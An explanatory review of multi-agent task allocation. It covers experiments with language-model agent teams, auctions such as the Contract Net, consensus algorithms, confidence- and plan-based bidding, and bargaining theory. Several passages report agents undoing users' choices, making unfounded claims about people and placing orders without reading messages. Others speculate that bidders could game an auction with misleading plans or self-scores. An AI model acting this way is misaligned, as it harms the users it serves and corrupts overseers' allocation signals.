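Paliskara and colleagues point out that the silent agents could still communicate through shared patient notes. Every agent can see a note or booking immediately, while a message goes to one agent, which sees it only on its next turn. This explains why silence did so little harm in the clinic and so much in the budget environment, which had no equivalent record of why each job mattered.

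It is less clear why talking made Opus 5 worse. In this set-up, sending a message ends the sender's turn, which may leave an urgent caller without an appointment, so one remedy told agents to book first and message afterwards. But lost turns are probably not the main cause, because Opus 5 teams reached 94–95% with three different sets of instructions, and only two of them told agents to book first. All three told agents to search the day's diary for a routine appointment to move before offering anything else.

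With the strongest set of instructions, the average success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both teams did better than their coordinators, which had success rates of 84.3% and 74.2% without these instructions. For Sonnet 5, requiring agents to act on what they heard about a patient from someone else, as with Dennis's daughter, also mattered.

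### When a message arrives too late

In one group-order scenario, four colleagues share a dinner order with a limit of $92. Darius has coeliac disease, and he asks the others in his notes not to spend the budget on a specially certified meal for him, because two plain gluten-free sides are enough. An order that respects this request costs $91.90. With Opus 5, the coordinator honoured requests like this twice as often as the peer team did. The coordinator also did better in the nine scenarios with a safety-related request, such as eating early because of medication.

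Across four models, in 94–99% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, a peer agent had sent the request to the agent that placed the order. But the ordering agent had the request in its context when it placed the order in only 47–67% of those runs. A message enters the recipient's context only after the recipient's current turn ends, and by then the recipient may have placed the order. Teams honored the request in 56–68% of runs when the ordering agent had seen it, compared with 19–36% when it had not.

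Agents also undid one another's choices. In 65–77% of the runs, at least one edit went against the user's request, for instance by removing a dish that the user wanted. Another Claude model, acting as judge, found that an agent made an unfounded claim about a person in more than half of the Claude runs. The researchers do not show that either behaviour caused the low scores.

Written house rules helped only partly. The rules barred agents from checking out early and from changing someone else's items without first getting a message from that person's agent. The success rate rose from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5, but agents still made over 90% of their edits to other people's items before getting such a message.

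The researchers then reran orders that had failed. With Opus 5, 45.5% succeeded when simply repeated, and about the same share, 47.4%, succeeded when only a lead could check out. A software check that blocked an order while the agent placing it had unread messages raised the success rate to 73.1%. The corresponding rates for Sonnet 5 were 30.3%, 29.4% and 62.3%. A lead can supply missing priorities, but putting it in charge of checkout doesn't make it read its messages.

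### Agents that share a goal

The users in these experiments want different things, but Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared ways of organising agents that all work on one task. They ran 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement, giving groups and single agents the same total computing budget. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, summarise an earlier version with 180 combinations, which lacked two software benchmarks added later.

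In the study, a single agent acts as the coordinator because it holds all the information. An orchestrator divides the work among other agents and checks their results. Independent agents never communicate, and a program joins their answers without comparing them. The hybrid has an orchestrator but also lets its workers communicate directly with each other.

| Arrangement | Average success | Extra turns compared with one agent | Change on financial analysis | Change on step-by-step crafting |
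|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | none | baseline | baseline |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 58% | +57% | −70% |
| Orchestrator | 46.3% | 285% | +81% | −50% |
| Peers | 47.7% | 263% | +75% | −42% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 515% | +73% | −39% |

The orchestrator and the peers have almost the same average success as one agent, but they take nearly four times as many turns. Success depends far more on the task. In financial analysis, one agent can study company filings while another reads the news and a third looks at operations, and someone then combines their findings. Crafting an object in the game Minecraft means looking up a recipe, moving the ingredients and making the object, in that order, so dividing the steps among three agents adds messages without saving any work.

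Kim and colleagues suggest that adding agents stops being worthwhile once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This threshold is a rough guide. On a benchmark of office tasks, a single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time, and a group of peer agents still did slightly better. On command-line tasks, a single agent succeeded only 34.4% of the time, yet adding an orchestrator made the results worse. The statistical effect behind the threshold also weakened under the researchers' stricter tests. The models, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are older than those in the shared-budget experiment, and none of the tasks had several users.

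They also estimate that errors grew 17.2-fold among independent agents and 4.4-fold under an orchestrator, which can catch mistakes before combining the answers. These estimates come from analysing the tokens in transcripts and measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, not failure rates. Groups failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

The amount of communication rises faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues extend their fitted curve to predict about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, compared with about 7 for one agent. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that token use per agent in application development was lowest at around eight agents, while total use kept rising. The team size that uses the fewest tokens per agent may not produce the best application.

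Agents can do well without a central plan when the parts of a job barely depend on one another. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and told them all to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned agents to particular sections of the code and had them work without contact.

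Running on Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The coordinating agents therefore used about 100,000 tokens per flaw, compared with 310,000 for the independent agents. But roughly half of the 266 flaws were outside the directories that the independent agents were told to search. Within those directories, Anthropic judges the number of tokens per flaw to be comparable. The coordinating agents' main advantage was that they could choose where to search, though they also built their own tools and specialised. A coordinator that assigned search areas badly would lose this main advantage. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the independent agents found nine that the coordinating agents missed.

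### Limits of the comparison

Scripts and language models play the users in Paliskara and colleagues' experiments, and language models helped to write the scenarios. Real users might change their minds, answer late or refuse a compromise. The clinic scenarios may also favour a single agent, because the researchers screened them during development to ensure that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could do well. The other environments have artificial features too, such as the rule that delays a message until the recipient's turn ends.

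The coordinator also sees private information that real principals may not agree to share. In the dinner scenario, it can read all four colleagues' health notes, including the biopsy that confirmed Darius's disease. In the budget scenario, its brief includes Rosa's admission that she can wait until Friday. Colleagues may be happy to share this, but rival companies would worry that the coordinator might leak it or favour someone else. A principal who knows it will lose priority by admitting it can wait also has a reason not to say so.

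The experiments also don't test what happens when a coordinator breaks down or someone takes control of it. Its failure would affect every user, but a peer team isn't automatically safer. In the dinner orders, one agent controls the checkout, and a mistake by that agent affects everybody's meal. None of the formations uses bidding, so the results can't show whether a market would have beaten either alternative.

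### A rule of choice

The evidence supports choosing in this order:

1. If the parts of the work don't affect one another, assign them in advance and let the agents work separately. If nobody knows where the useful work lies, let the agents choose their own parts and record their choices where all can see them.
2. If the parts do interact and the principals are willing to show their requests to one decider, use a coordinator. Tell it how to rank the requests and whether it may refuse some of them entirely.
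3. If the principals want to keep their own agents but accept a common decider, use a team lead with the same ranking rule. Keep the facts in a shared record, and have the software block any final step while the agent taking it has unread messages.
4. If the principals won't reveal their reasons or accept a common decider, use bids or bargaining. Neither Paliskara and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues tested this case with rival principals, so the choice has to rest on what each agent could gain by holding out or misreporting.

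## Allocating tasks by announcement and bid

Principals who won't explain their reasons to a common decider may still let their agents bid on tasks. The best-known procedure for this is the Contract Net Protocol, which Smith specified for a group of processors and tried out on a distributed sensing problem (*The Contract Net Protocol*, 1980). *Applications of the Contract Net Framework* (Smith, 1980) calls this way of assigning tasks mutual selection, because the agent with the task chooses among bidders and each bidder chooses among announced tasks.

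*Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (Davis and Smith, 1981) presents the contract net as a way for a loosely connected group to solve problems cooperatively. Members of such a group have no reason to lie in their bids, but even honest bids can produce a poor allocation. Rival principals do have a reason to lie, and designing payments that make honesty worthwhile for them is a separate problem.

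### Four messages

The agent that gives a task away is its *manager*, and the agent that takes it on is the *contractor*. For example, the shop's newsletter agent might need another agent to check its 10,000 email addresses.

1. *Announcement.* The manager outlines the task and states who may bid, what a bid must contain and when bidding closes. The newsletter agent asks for a finishing time from any agent that can read the customer list, and allows five minutes for replies.
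2. *Bid.* Each eligible agent compares the task with the others on offer and replies if it wants this one. The billing agent offers to finish by 11:00 and the records agent by 11:40.
3. *Award.* The manager ranks the bids and sends the winner the full details. The billing agent receives the list of addresses.
4. *Report.* The contractor sends back the checked addresses, perhaps after some progress reports.

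A contractor can also split its task and announce the parts, which makes it the manager of those parts. Work can therefore spread through a large group without any agent seeing all of it.

The protocol lets the manager decide what counts as the best bid. *Verification of Relational Multiagent Systems with Data Types (Extended Version)* (2014) formalizes a version in which the manager stores each price it receives and awards the task to the lowest bidder. The manager may award the task as soon as it has one proposal, so it can miss a cheaper one if it doesn't wait for the deadline.

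Bidders need a rule too. Sandholm (1993), in *An Implementation of the Contract Net Protocol Based on Marginal Cost Calculations*, has each agent work out how much the new task $t$ would add to the cost of the tasks $T_k$ that it already has:

$$b_k(t) = c(T_k \cup \{t\}) - c(T_k).$$

Sam already drives to the north school, so he could bid 0 minutes to take Ruth's child there. A parent with no other reason to go would bid 30.

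Sending every announcement to everyone creates a lot of traffic in a large group. *COALESCE* (Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues, 2025) lists remedies such as announcing a task only to selected agents or setting a threshold for bids. It also notes that the basic protocol handles failed tasks simplistically.

### The order of announcement

Suppose the agents in the earlier cost table, each able to take only one task, bid their true costs.

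| Announced first | First task | Second task | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | A bids 2, B 3, C 6; A wins | B bids 9, C 7; C wins | 9 |
| Task 2 | A bids 3, B 9, C 7; A wins | B bids 3, C 6; B wins | 6 |

The manager gets the best total only if it happens to announce task 2 first. If it announces task 1 first, A makes the lowest bid, 2, but the manager can't tell from the bids that A is also the only agent that would bid low on task 2.

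### Auctions for single tasks and for bundles

A *single-item auction* sells one item at a time. Here, it gives one task to the lowest bidder. If a manager runs several such auctions at once, A wins both tasks but can do only one. A *sequential auction* runs them one after another, so agents can consider earlier results when they bid, but the outcome still depends on the order. Letting the lowest bid on any remaining task win each round doesn't help, because A's bid of 2 for task 1 wins first and the total is again 9.

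Simultaneous auctions also expose bidders to a loss when one task changes how much work another takes. The postman in the earlier example can carry an extra letter without walking further, but only until he takes on two more addresses. Those addresses alone would add 1 unit to his round. If he bids 0 for the letter and 1 for the addresses, he may win both and be paid only 1 for walking 3 extra units.

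In a *combinatorial auction*, agents bid on bundles of tasks. The postman can ask 0 for the letter, 1 for the addresses or 3 for both, and an auctioneer looks for the set of bids that covers every task once at the lowest total price. In the cost table example, each agent submits its prices for both tasks and states that it will accept only one. The auctioneer compares the six possible assignments and finds the one with the lowest total, which is 6.

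The drawback is that the number of bundles grows rapidly, from 7 for three tasks to 1,048,575 for twenty. No known method chooses the winning bids quickly in every case. In practice, agents bid on a few bundles that they think are likely to be useful, and the best allocation may require one that nobody bid on.

### Trading tasks after the award

Another remedy is to let agents exchange tasks after an auction. Suppose the manager announced task 1 first, so A has task 1, C has task 2 and the total is 9.

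| Exchange | New allocation | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| A passes task 1 to B | B does task 1, C does task 2 | 10 |
| C passes task 2 to B | A does task 1, B does task 2 | 11 |
| A and C swap tasks | C does task 1, A does task 2 | 9 |
| A passes task 1 to B, and C passes task 2 to A | B does task 1, A does task 2 | 6 |

No transfer of one task and no swap between two agents lowers the total cost. The exchange among all three lowers it by 3, and with payments everyone can gain from it. C gives up a task that costs it 7, while A's cost rises by 1 and B's by 3. If C pays A 2 and B 4, each agent gains 1.

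Sandholm (1998), in *Contract Types for Satisficing Task Allocation*, distinguishes four kinds of exchange:

- A *one-task contract* moves one task from one agent to another, as in the original protocol.
- A *cluster contract* moves several tasks together. If Ruth and Sam each had two children at the north school, moving one child to the other car would save nothing, because both cars would still go. Moving two saves a 30-minute trip.
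- In a *swap*, two agents each give the other one task. If A had task 1 and B had task 2, at a total cost of 11, a swap would bring it down to 6.
- A *multi-agent contract* involves at least three agents, each passing on single tasks, as in the last row of the table.

Sandholm assumes that agents accept only contracts that benefit them. Since payments can divide any saving among the agents involved, a contract can be made acceptable to all of them exactly when it lowers the total cost. He proves that no single kind of contract is enough to guarantee the lowest total cost. Even agents that may use all four kinds, one at a time, can get stuck in a costlier allocation that no single contract improves.

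The agents can't get stuck if a single contract may combine all four kinds, moving any number of tasks among any number of agents at once. They reach the cheapest allocation in a finite number of steps, whichever cost-saving contracts they accept along the way. If the present allocation isn't the cheapest, moving straight to the cheapest one is itself a contract that saves money. And because every contract lowers the total cost, the agents never return to an earlier allocation.

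That makes the theorem less useful, because finding the right contract can be as hard as solving the whole problem centrally. Three agents can divide twenty tasks in about 3.5 billion ways. Sandholm also shows that one-task contracts can always lead to the optimum if agents accept temporary losses. In the example, A would first pass task 1 to B, raising the total from 9 to 10, and C would then pass task 2 to A. A designer who controls all the agents could allow such losses, but agents with separate principals would need assurance that the second step will follow. Reassigning tasks is also easier before work starts, since breaking a contract later can waste what the contractor has already done.

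### Agreeing without an auctioneer

A manager has to be able to reach its bidders, which isn't always possible for a team of drones whose radios cover only short distances. The consensus-based bundle algorithm, from *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* by Choi, Brunet and How (2009), needs no auctioneer. Each agent gives a task a score, such as the value of finishing it minus the cost that it adds, and the agents repeat these steps:

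1. Each agent builds a *bundle*, starting with the tasks it already holds. It adds the task with the highest score, given what is already in the bundle, as long as that score beats the highest bid it has heard of for the task. It continues until it has no more room or finds nothing worth adding.
2. Each agent sends its neighbours a list of the highest bid that it knows of for each task and the name of the bidder. The list also has time stamps that show how recent its information is.
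3. Each agent updates its own list, using the time stamps to ignore old news.
4. An agent that finds it has lost a task drops it, together with every task that it added later. It had scored those on the assumption that it would also do the lost one.

They stop when nobody's list changes. Suppose finishing either task in the cost table is worth 10. A then scores 8 for task 1 and 7 for task 2, B scores 7 and 1, and C scores 4 and 3. All three first bid on task 1, and A wins with 8. B and C then bid 1 and 3 for task 2, and C wins. The agents again reach the allocation costing 9, although nobody chose an order of announcement.

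Choi, Brunet and How prove that the agents always settle on an allocation in which no two have the same task. A central program would reach the same allocation by repeatedly awarding the highest-scoring combination of agent and task. The allocation's total score is at least half the best possible, and in the example it is 11 out of a possible 14. This guarantee applies only to scores, so it doesn't ensure that the cost is at most double the minimum.

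The proof requires *diminishing marginal gain*, which means that a task never becomes more attractive to an agent as its bundle grows. This is reasonable for a drone if each extra stop delays the next and late arrivals are worth less. It fails when costs are concave but not modular, as in the school run, where an agent taking one child to the north school can take a second without an extra trip. Agents may then keep outbidding one another and dropping tasks without settling. Johnson, Choi and colleagues restore convergence in *Allowing Non-Submodular Score Functions in Distributed Task Allocation* (2012) by never letting an agent publish a bid higher than the ones already in its bundle.

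*A Formal Analysis and Taxonomy of Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (Gerkey and Matarić, 2004) classifies problems by whether a robot can do one task at a time or several, whether a task needs one robot or several, and whether the allocation covers only the present or also future work. The cost table belongs to the easiest class, with one task per robot, one robot per task and no future work, which a central program can solve exactly and quickly. The bundle algorithm lets robots plan a series of tasks, which turns allocation into a much harder scheduling problem. The taxonomy doesn't cover cases where one robot's costs depend on what another is doing, so it excludes agents that edit the same line of code.

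### What a language model can bid

A robot can estimate the length of a route. An agent running on a language model often doesn't know how long a task will take it, or whether it will succeed. Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, use the agent's confidence as the basis of its bid. Where a test has no ready-made parts, a planner splits each question into at most four steps. Each candidate model rates its chance of completing a step correctly, and the bid is

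$$b = \hat p^{\,\gamma} - \beta C.$$

Here $\hat p$ is the corrected confidence, $C$ is a cost score from 0 to 1 that combines price and speed, and $\beta$ sets how much cost matters. The exponent $\gamma$, which is at most 1, makes differences between high confidences count for less. For example, when $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a strong model with a confidence of 0.9 and a cost of 0.8 beats a cheap one with a confidence of 0.7 and a cost of 0.2, by 0.82 to 0.68. Raising $\beta$ to 0.5 makes the cheap model win by 0.6 to 0.5.

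The correction is necessary because language models tend to be overconfident. The average gap between reported confidence and actual accuracy was 0.357 for Qwen3-14B and 0.222 for a version of Grok 4.1. An auction makes this worse because it favors the model that reports the highest confidence. Zhou and colleagues therefore collected answers to public test questions, grouped the questions by type and adjusted each model's reported confidence to match how often it had been right. This reduced Grok's gap to 0.023.

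| Test | Best single model | Auction, raw confidence | Auction, corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| General knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| Scientific programming (SciCode, sub-problems) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| Questions about scientific papers (SPIQA, strict score) | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| Mathematics with pictures (MathVision) | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

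When the models bid their raw confidence, the auction did worse than a single model on four of the five tests. Correcting the bids improved the AIME result by one problem out of 30. The largest gain came on SPIQA, where the two candidates had different strengths. Grok was better at finding the right figure in a paper, and Qwen was better at reasoning about it. The auction sent 81.1% of the retrieval work to Grok and a third of the reasoning work, mostly the harder cases, to Qwen.

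*Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, SALE, that uses plans as bids instead. Each agent first writes a short plan for the task. SALE estimates the cost from the agent's price per token and the length of its plan, since longer plans tend to lead to longer runs. It estimates the value mainly from scores of 0 to 5 that all the agents, including the bidder, give the plan. The plan with the lowest cost minus value wins, and the agent that wrote it carries it out. The auction takes less than 1% of the computing cost of the average task.

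A plan can show mistakes that a number would not. The largest agent in the experiment sometimes relied on memory when it should have searched, or skipped checks that smaller agents made, and these habits were already visible in its plans.

Both systems assume that bidders won't try to manipulate the result. An agent that wanted to win under SALE could write a misleadingly short plan and give itself a 5. One operator ran all the agents in these experiments and none of them was paid, so the results provide little evidence about agents working for rival principals.

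### Auctions compared with routers

A *router* chooses an agent from the description of the task, without asking the agents anything. When one operator runs all the agents, a router is the obvious alternative to bidding. Alazraki and colleagues compared SALE with three routers and with FrugalGPT, a *cascade* that tries agents one after another until an answer looks reliable. The agents were four sizes of the Qwen3 model, from 4 to 32 billion parameters. The 753 tasks would take a human expert from a few seconds to an hour.

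| Method | Search: correct | Search: price | Coding: correct | Coding: price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest agent alone | 63.8% | $0.36 | 58.4% | $0.36 |
| Willingness-to-Pay router | 62.4% | $0.32 | 50.1% | $0.11 |
| CARROT router | 61.3% | $0.28 | 57.1% | $0.31 |
| TensorOpera router | 63.0% | $0.33 | 58.4% | $0.36 |
| FrugalGPT cascade | 61.0% | $0.51 | 50.4% | $0.57 |
| SALE, one round of bids | 66.4% | $0.24 | 59.9% | $0.27 |
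| SALE, with revised bids | 67.3% | $0.21 | 61.1% | $0.27 |

Prices are per million tokens. SALE was more accurate than every alternative in both fields, and it used the largest agent 52% less than if that agent had done all the work. Alazraki and colleagues report an overall cost reduction of 35%. Their percentages match the fall in the price per token, so an operator's bill would fall by as much only if the smaller agents didn't use more tokens.

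The choice of agent matters most when tasks vary in difficulty. The smallest agent scored 87% as high as the largest on search tasks that an expert could finish in six seconds, but only 25% as high on those that took an expert between 12.5 minutes and an hour.

Routers did as well as auctions on some tasks. On coding tasks that take an expert between 6 and 30 seconds, the router CARROT got 82.3% right at $0.25, and the auction SALE got 82.0% right at $0.27. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, FrugalGPT tied with the auction on SciCode at 44.4%, and another cascade, which calls in a stronger model when repeated answers disagree, reached 45.4%. The auction's correction was trained on competition programming, which may not resemble scientific code closely enough. On MMLU-Pro, the router AdaptiveLLM scored 69.3%, slightly more than the 69.1% the auction scored when the weaker model did the planning.

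The auction scored 71.9% with the stronger planner, but much of the gain came from other sources. Splitting the questions into steps raised the strong model's score from 68.1% to 70.0% without any auction. Zhou and colleagues also report that the system scores 71.9% when it learns from the correct answers as it goes along, and 70.7% without them. An operator without an answer key should therefore expect the auction to add about 0.7 points to what planning achieves.

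Bids seem worth collecting when agents have different strengths and the task description doesn't reveal which strengths the task needs. For short, routine tasks, or where one model is better at everything, a router or a single model is enough. SALE's lead may not hold for stronger models, since its largest agent is small by current standards.

### Letting agents revise their bids

In the original protocol a bid is final, but circumstances may change before the work starts. Lajili and Brahmi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Scheduling with LLM-Assisted Contract Net Negotiation for Stream Processing*, add further rounds of bidding. Their system, MAS-DecStream, moves continuous data-processing jobs between clusters of computers, such as the analysis of a patient's heart signal. It works as follows:

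1. An agent for an overloaded cluster announces a job, with its requirements and deadline.
2. Agents for other clusters check their present and predicted capacity, then make a proposal or refuse.
3. Ordinary software rejects proposals that break a fixed limit, such as the available memory.
4. If the remaining proposals are close or uncertain, the first agent discloses more, for example a warning about reliability, and asks those bidders to revise.
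5. After at most three rounds, the software awards the job to the best proposal that still meets the limits. If there is none, the job waits or goes to the cloud.

In the heart-signal example, the cluster with the best first proposal turns out to be unsafe once its agent learns more, so the job goes to another cluster. A language model writes and interprets the messages, but it can't override the limits.

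Lajili and Brahmi simulated a five-minute surge in work, divided into 30 periods. The classical protocol missed the deadline in 53% of the periods. A multi-round version with fixed rules and no language model missed it in 37%, but its overall utility was slightly lower, at 1.03 compared with 1.11. The full system missed it in 3%, which is one period, and had a utility of 1.61. It needed three times as many messages as the classical protocol and spent 84 seconds on language-model reasoning.

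The language model may not be responsible for the drop from 37% to 3%, because the full system also received qualitative information that the rule-based version did not. Lajili and Brahmi say they can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of that information.

Fixed rules came much closer to matching the full system in another test, in which 20 agents handled 12 requests at once. The classical protocol resolved none of the conflicts because it made each award without reserving capacity for the other requests. The rule-based version reserved capacity after each award and resolved 86%, while the full system resolved 91%. Neither committed more capacity than a cluster had. The full system's advantage in utility shrank from 22% with 5 agents to 4% with 20, so most of the benefit came from tracking the capacity already committed on each cluster.

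A third test used 25 cases with known best destinations. The rule-based version scored 82%. Of the 30 combinations of language model and prompt that Lajili and Brahmi tried, eight scored lower, and the best got every case right. Each combination ran only once, so the perfect score may be partly due to luck.

SALE also allows a second bid, but only from agents cheaper than the provisional winner. Before bidding again, these agents see winning and losing plans from similar past auctions. As these records built up, the smallest agent's share of search tasks rose from 3.7% to 11.1%. The records don't show whether a winning plan worked, so agents could in principle learn to impress the jury without getting better at the tasks. That doesn't seem to have happened here, since accuracy rose slightly with the second bid.

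### Giving unproven agents a chance

A manager that chooses contractors by past performance may never discover a good newcomer. In COALESCE, a system by Bhatt and colleagues, an agent therefore ignores its ranking in about 10% of decisions and hires a contractor at random. The agent compares the cost of doing a job itself with each contractor's price plus the expected costs of transferring data, checking the result and dealing with failure.

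In simulations, the system reduced costs by an average of 41.8%. Bhatt and colleagues report that with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the contractors, it reduced costs by 20.3% over 240 tasks, but by only 1.9% in a 35-task run without random hiring. They conclude that random hiring is essential.

COALESCE's own figures make the 20.3% saving hard to believe. The paper puts the cost of doing a task locally at $0.00002 and the cheapest contractor's price at $0.80, so hiring anyone should have raised the bill enormously. It also reports savings of up to 344.4% on individual tasks, although a saving cannot exceed 100%. It gives the number of confirmed calls to the outside models as 4 in one place and 28 in another, both far below the 240 tasks. The case for trying newcomers rests on reasoning rather than these results, and a cautious manager could try them on small tasks whose results are easy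 to check. COALESCE's random choice instead skips the usual check that the contractor has the right skills.

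## Bargaining over who does what

An auction needs someone to collect bids, and bidders who serve different principals will usually expect payment. Ruth and Sam have no auctioneer and exchange no money. They can only swap school trips, and they must agree on who gets the larger share of the 50 minutes saved. Two programs in this position need rules for exchanging offers and a strategy for deciding when to concede.

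### The postmen problem

Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989), in *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*, study the problem using the example of two postmen, who each have a bag of letters to deliver before returning to the post office. The only effort involved is walking, mailboxes never fill up, and the postmen may exchange letters before they set out. Parents who divide up the school run face a problem with the same structure.

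Each postman wants to minimize his expected walking distance, ignores past and future dealings, and can check that the other keeps his promises. Each also knows which letters the other has. This is a strong assumption, because a postman might gain by hiding some of his letters or inventing others.

They can rule out most deals before making any offers, because only deals that are both individually rational and Pareto optimal are worth discussing. These deals form the *negotiation set*, which Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove is never empty. Ruth and Sam's negotiation set has five deals. The last column shows the product of their savings, which determines where the bargaining ends.

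| Ruth drives to | Sam drives to | Ruth saves | Sam saves | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nowhere | all three schools | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| south | north and east | 30 | 20 | 600 |
| north | south and east | 20 | 30 | 600 |
| east | north and south | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| north and south | east | 0 | 50 | 0 |

### Conceding step by step

In the *monotonic concession protocol*, two agents negotiate in rounds, each proposing a deal from the negotiation set at the same time. After the first round, an agent either repeats its last offer or concedes by offering a deal that is worse for itself and better for the other. It can't take a concession back. The agents reach agreement when one offers the other at least as much as its own proposal would give it. If neither concedes in a round, they end up with the conflict deal.

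These rules don't settle who should concede. The *Zeuthen rule*, named after the economist Frederik Zeuthen, compares what the agents would lose from a breakdown. Suppose A is asking for deal $a$ and B is asking for deal $b$. A can accept $b$, or hold out for $a$ and risk that B won't move. If A puts the probability of that at $p$, holding out is worth $(1-p)\,u_A(a)$ on average. This beats accepting only if $p$ is below

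$$\text{Risk}_A = \frac{u_A(a) - u_A(b)}{u_A(a)}.$$

When agents A and B bargain, A's risk is the highest chance of breakdown that A should tolerate. It is close to 1 when B's offer is almost worthless to A, because A has little to lose. Under the Zeuthen rule, the agent with the lower risk makes the smallest concession that obliges the other to concede next. If the risks are equal, both concede.

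Suppose three deals give agents A and B utilities of (10, 2), (7, 6) and (3, 9). Each agent starts by proposing the deal that gives it the most utility.

| Round | A offers | B offers | A's risk | B's risk | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 2) | (3, 9) | (10 − 3)/10 = 0.70 | (9 − 2)/9 = 0.78 | A |
| 2 | (7, 6) | (3, 9) | (7 − 3)/7 = 0.57 | (9 − 6)/9 = 0.33 | B |
| 3 | (7, 6) | (7, 6) | | | agreement |

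The agreed deal has the largest product of utilities, 42, compared with 20 and 27 for the others. This follows from the definition of risk. A's risk equals $1 - u_A(b)/u_A(a)$ and B's equals $1 - u_B(a)/u_B(b)$, so A's is lower exactly when

$$u_A(a)\,u_B(a) < u_A(b)\,u_B(b).$$

In each round, the agent whose offer has the smaller product concedes. Zlotkin and Rosenschein credit the economist John Harsanyi with proving that two agents using this rule always agree on the deal with the largest product.

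### Nash's solution

John Nash had arrived at the same product in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) without considering offers and counteroffers at all. He listed four conditions, or axioms, that a reasonable agreement should meet:

- *Pareto optimality.* No other possible agreement helps one agent without hurting the other.
- *Symmetry.* If swapping the two agents leaves the problem unchanged, they get equal utilities.
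- *Invariance to units.* Measuring an agent's utility on a different scale, or from a different zero point, doesn't change the agreement.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* Removing options that the agents wouldn't have chosen anyway doesn't change the agreement.

Nash proved that only one solution meets all four, the one that maximises the product of the agents' gains over what they get if they fail to agree. If A's utilities in the example are converted from minutes to seconds, every product grows 60-fold and (7, 6) still has the largest. A rule that maximised total utility would depend on how a minute of A's time compares with a minute of B's, which rival principals may never agree on.

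The last axiom is the most disputed. If (10, 2) became impossible, A's best possible outcome would fall from 10 to 7, but Nash's solution would stay at (7, 6). Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proposed a solution that takes each agent's best possible outcome into account.

Nash also assumed that the agents can agree to a lottery between any two deals. Without lotteries, the Zeuthen rule runs into trouble.

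### Lotteries over who does the work

Under the Zeuthen rule, Ruth and Sam's bargaining narrows to the two deals in which their savings multiply to 600. Ruth asks for the one that saves her 30 minutes, and Sam asks for the one that saves him 30. Each has a risk of 10/30, so both should concede. If they do, each offers the deal the other first asked for, and a coin toss decides between the two deals. Each then saves 25 minutes on average.

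But if Sam knows that Ruth's agent will concede, his agent should hold firm and save him 30 minutes for certain. If Ruth's agent also holds firm, neither person saves anything. The Zeuthen rule is unstable here because a designer can gain by building an agent that breaks it.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein's first remedy is for each agent to decide at random whether to make the last concession. By their formula, Ruth and Sam should each concede with 80% probability. Neither then gains by behaving differently. But both hold firm 4% of the time, which lowers the average saving from 25 minutes to 24.

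Their second remedy is to let the agents offer lotteries from the start. In a *mixed deal*, the agents divide the tasks into two parts, and a draw decides who does which part. For example, Ruth might have a 90% chance of driving to the south school and a 10% chance of driving to the north and east schools, with Sam doing the other part in either case. Ruth would then drive for 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 70 = 25 minutes on average and Sam for 65, so each would save 25. The product of their savings is 625, which is higher than for any deal without a lottery.

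Changing the odds in a mixed deal shifts expected work between the agents without changing the total, so the product of their utilities is largest when both save the same amount. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that agents using the Zeuthen rule on mixed deals always end with equal utilities, and that the rule is then stable. It is stable because the agents can adjust the probabilities finely enough to close the gap between the last two offers, which had given them an opportunity to cheat.

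They also prove that some *all-or-nothing deal*, in which one agent does everything, is as good as any other deal on average. The postmen's costs are subadditive, so having one of them do everything wastes no walking. Ruth could drive all the children with probability 5/18 and Sam with probability 13/18, and each would again save 25 minutes on average. However, Ruth's worst morning would take 90 minutes instead of 70, which matters to a principal who dislikes risk. Agents who share the work may also finish it sooner. If the same tasks come up every day, the agents can take turns instead of drawing lots.

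### When the goals exclude each other

A lottery can also decide whose goal the agents achieve. In the conflict version of the blocks example, either agent could achieve its goal alone with 2 operations. If each goal is worth 5 operations, a fair lottery gives each agent a 50% chance of gaining 3, or 1.5 on average. Without an agreement, both might gain nothing.

Drawing lots can be better even when both goals are achievable. In the compromise version, with goals worth 5, achieving both gave each agent an expected gain of only 1. If the agents draw lots and achieve only the winner's goal, each again gains 1.5 on average. Achieving both is better only if each goal is worth more than 6. Zlotkin and Rosenschein show in their work on state oriented domains that all the agents may prefer such a partial agreement, and give a *Unified Negotiation Protocol* that works in cooperative, compromise and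 conflict encounters.

Agents with incompatible goals can also cooperate on the work that both goals need, then draw lots to decide which goal to complete. Suppose two departments want different front pages for the shop's website, and each values its own page at 10 hours of work. Preparing the photographs takes 8 hours for an agent working alone, but only 2 hours each if the two agents pool their material. Putting up a page takes 3 more hours. If the agents drew lots first and the winner worked alone, it would spend 11 hours on a page worth 10. If they prepare the photographs together and then draw lots, each expects to gain ½ × (10 − 3) − 2 = 1.5 hours. The loser will have worked 2 hours without getting its page, so the departments need some way to stop it from putting up that page after the draw.

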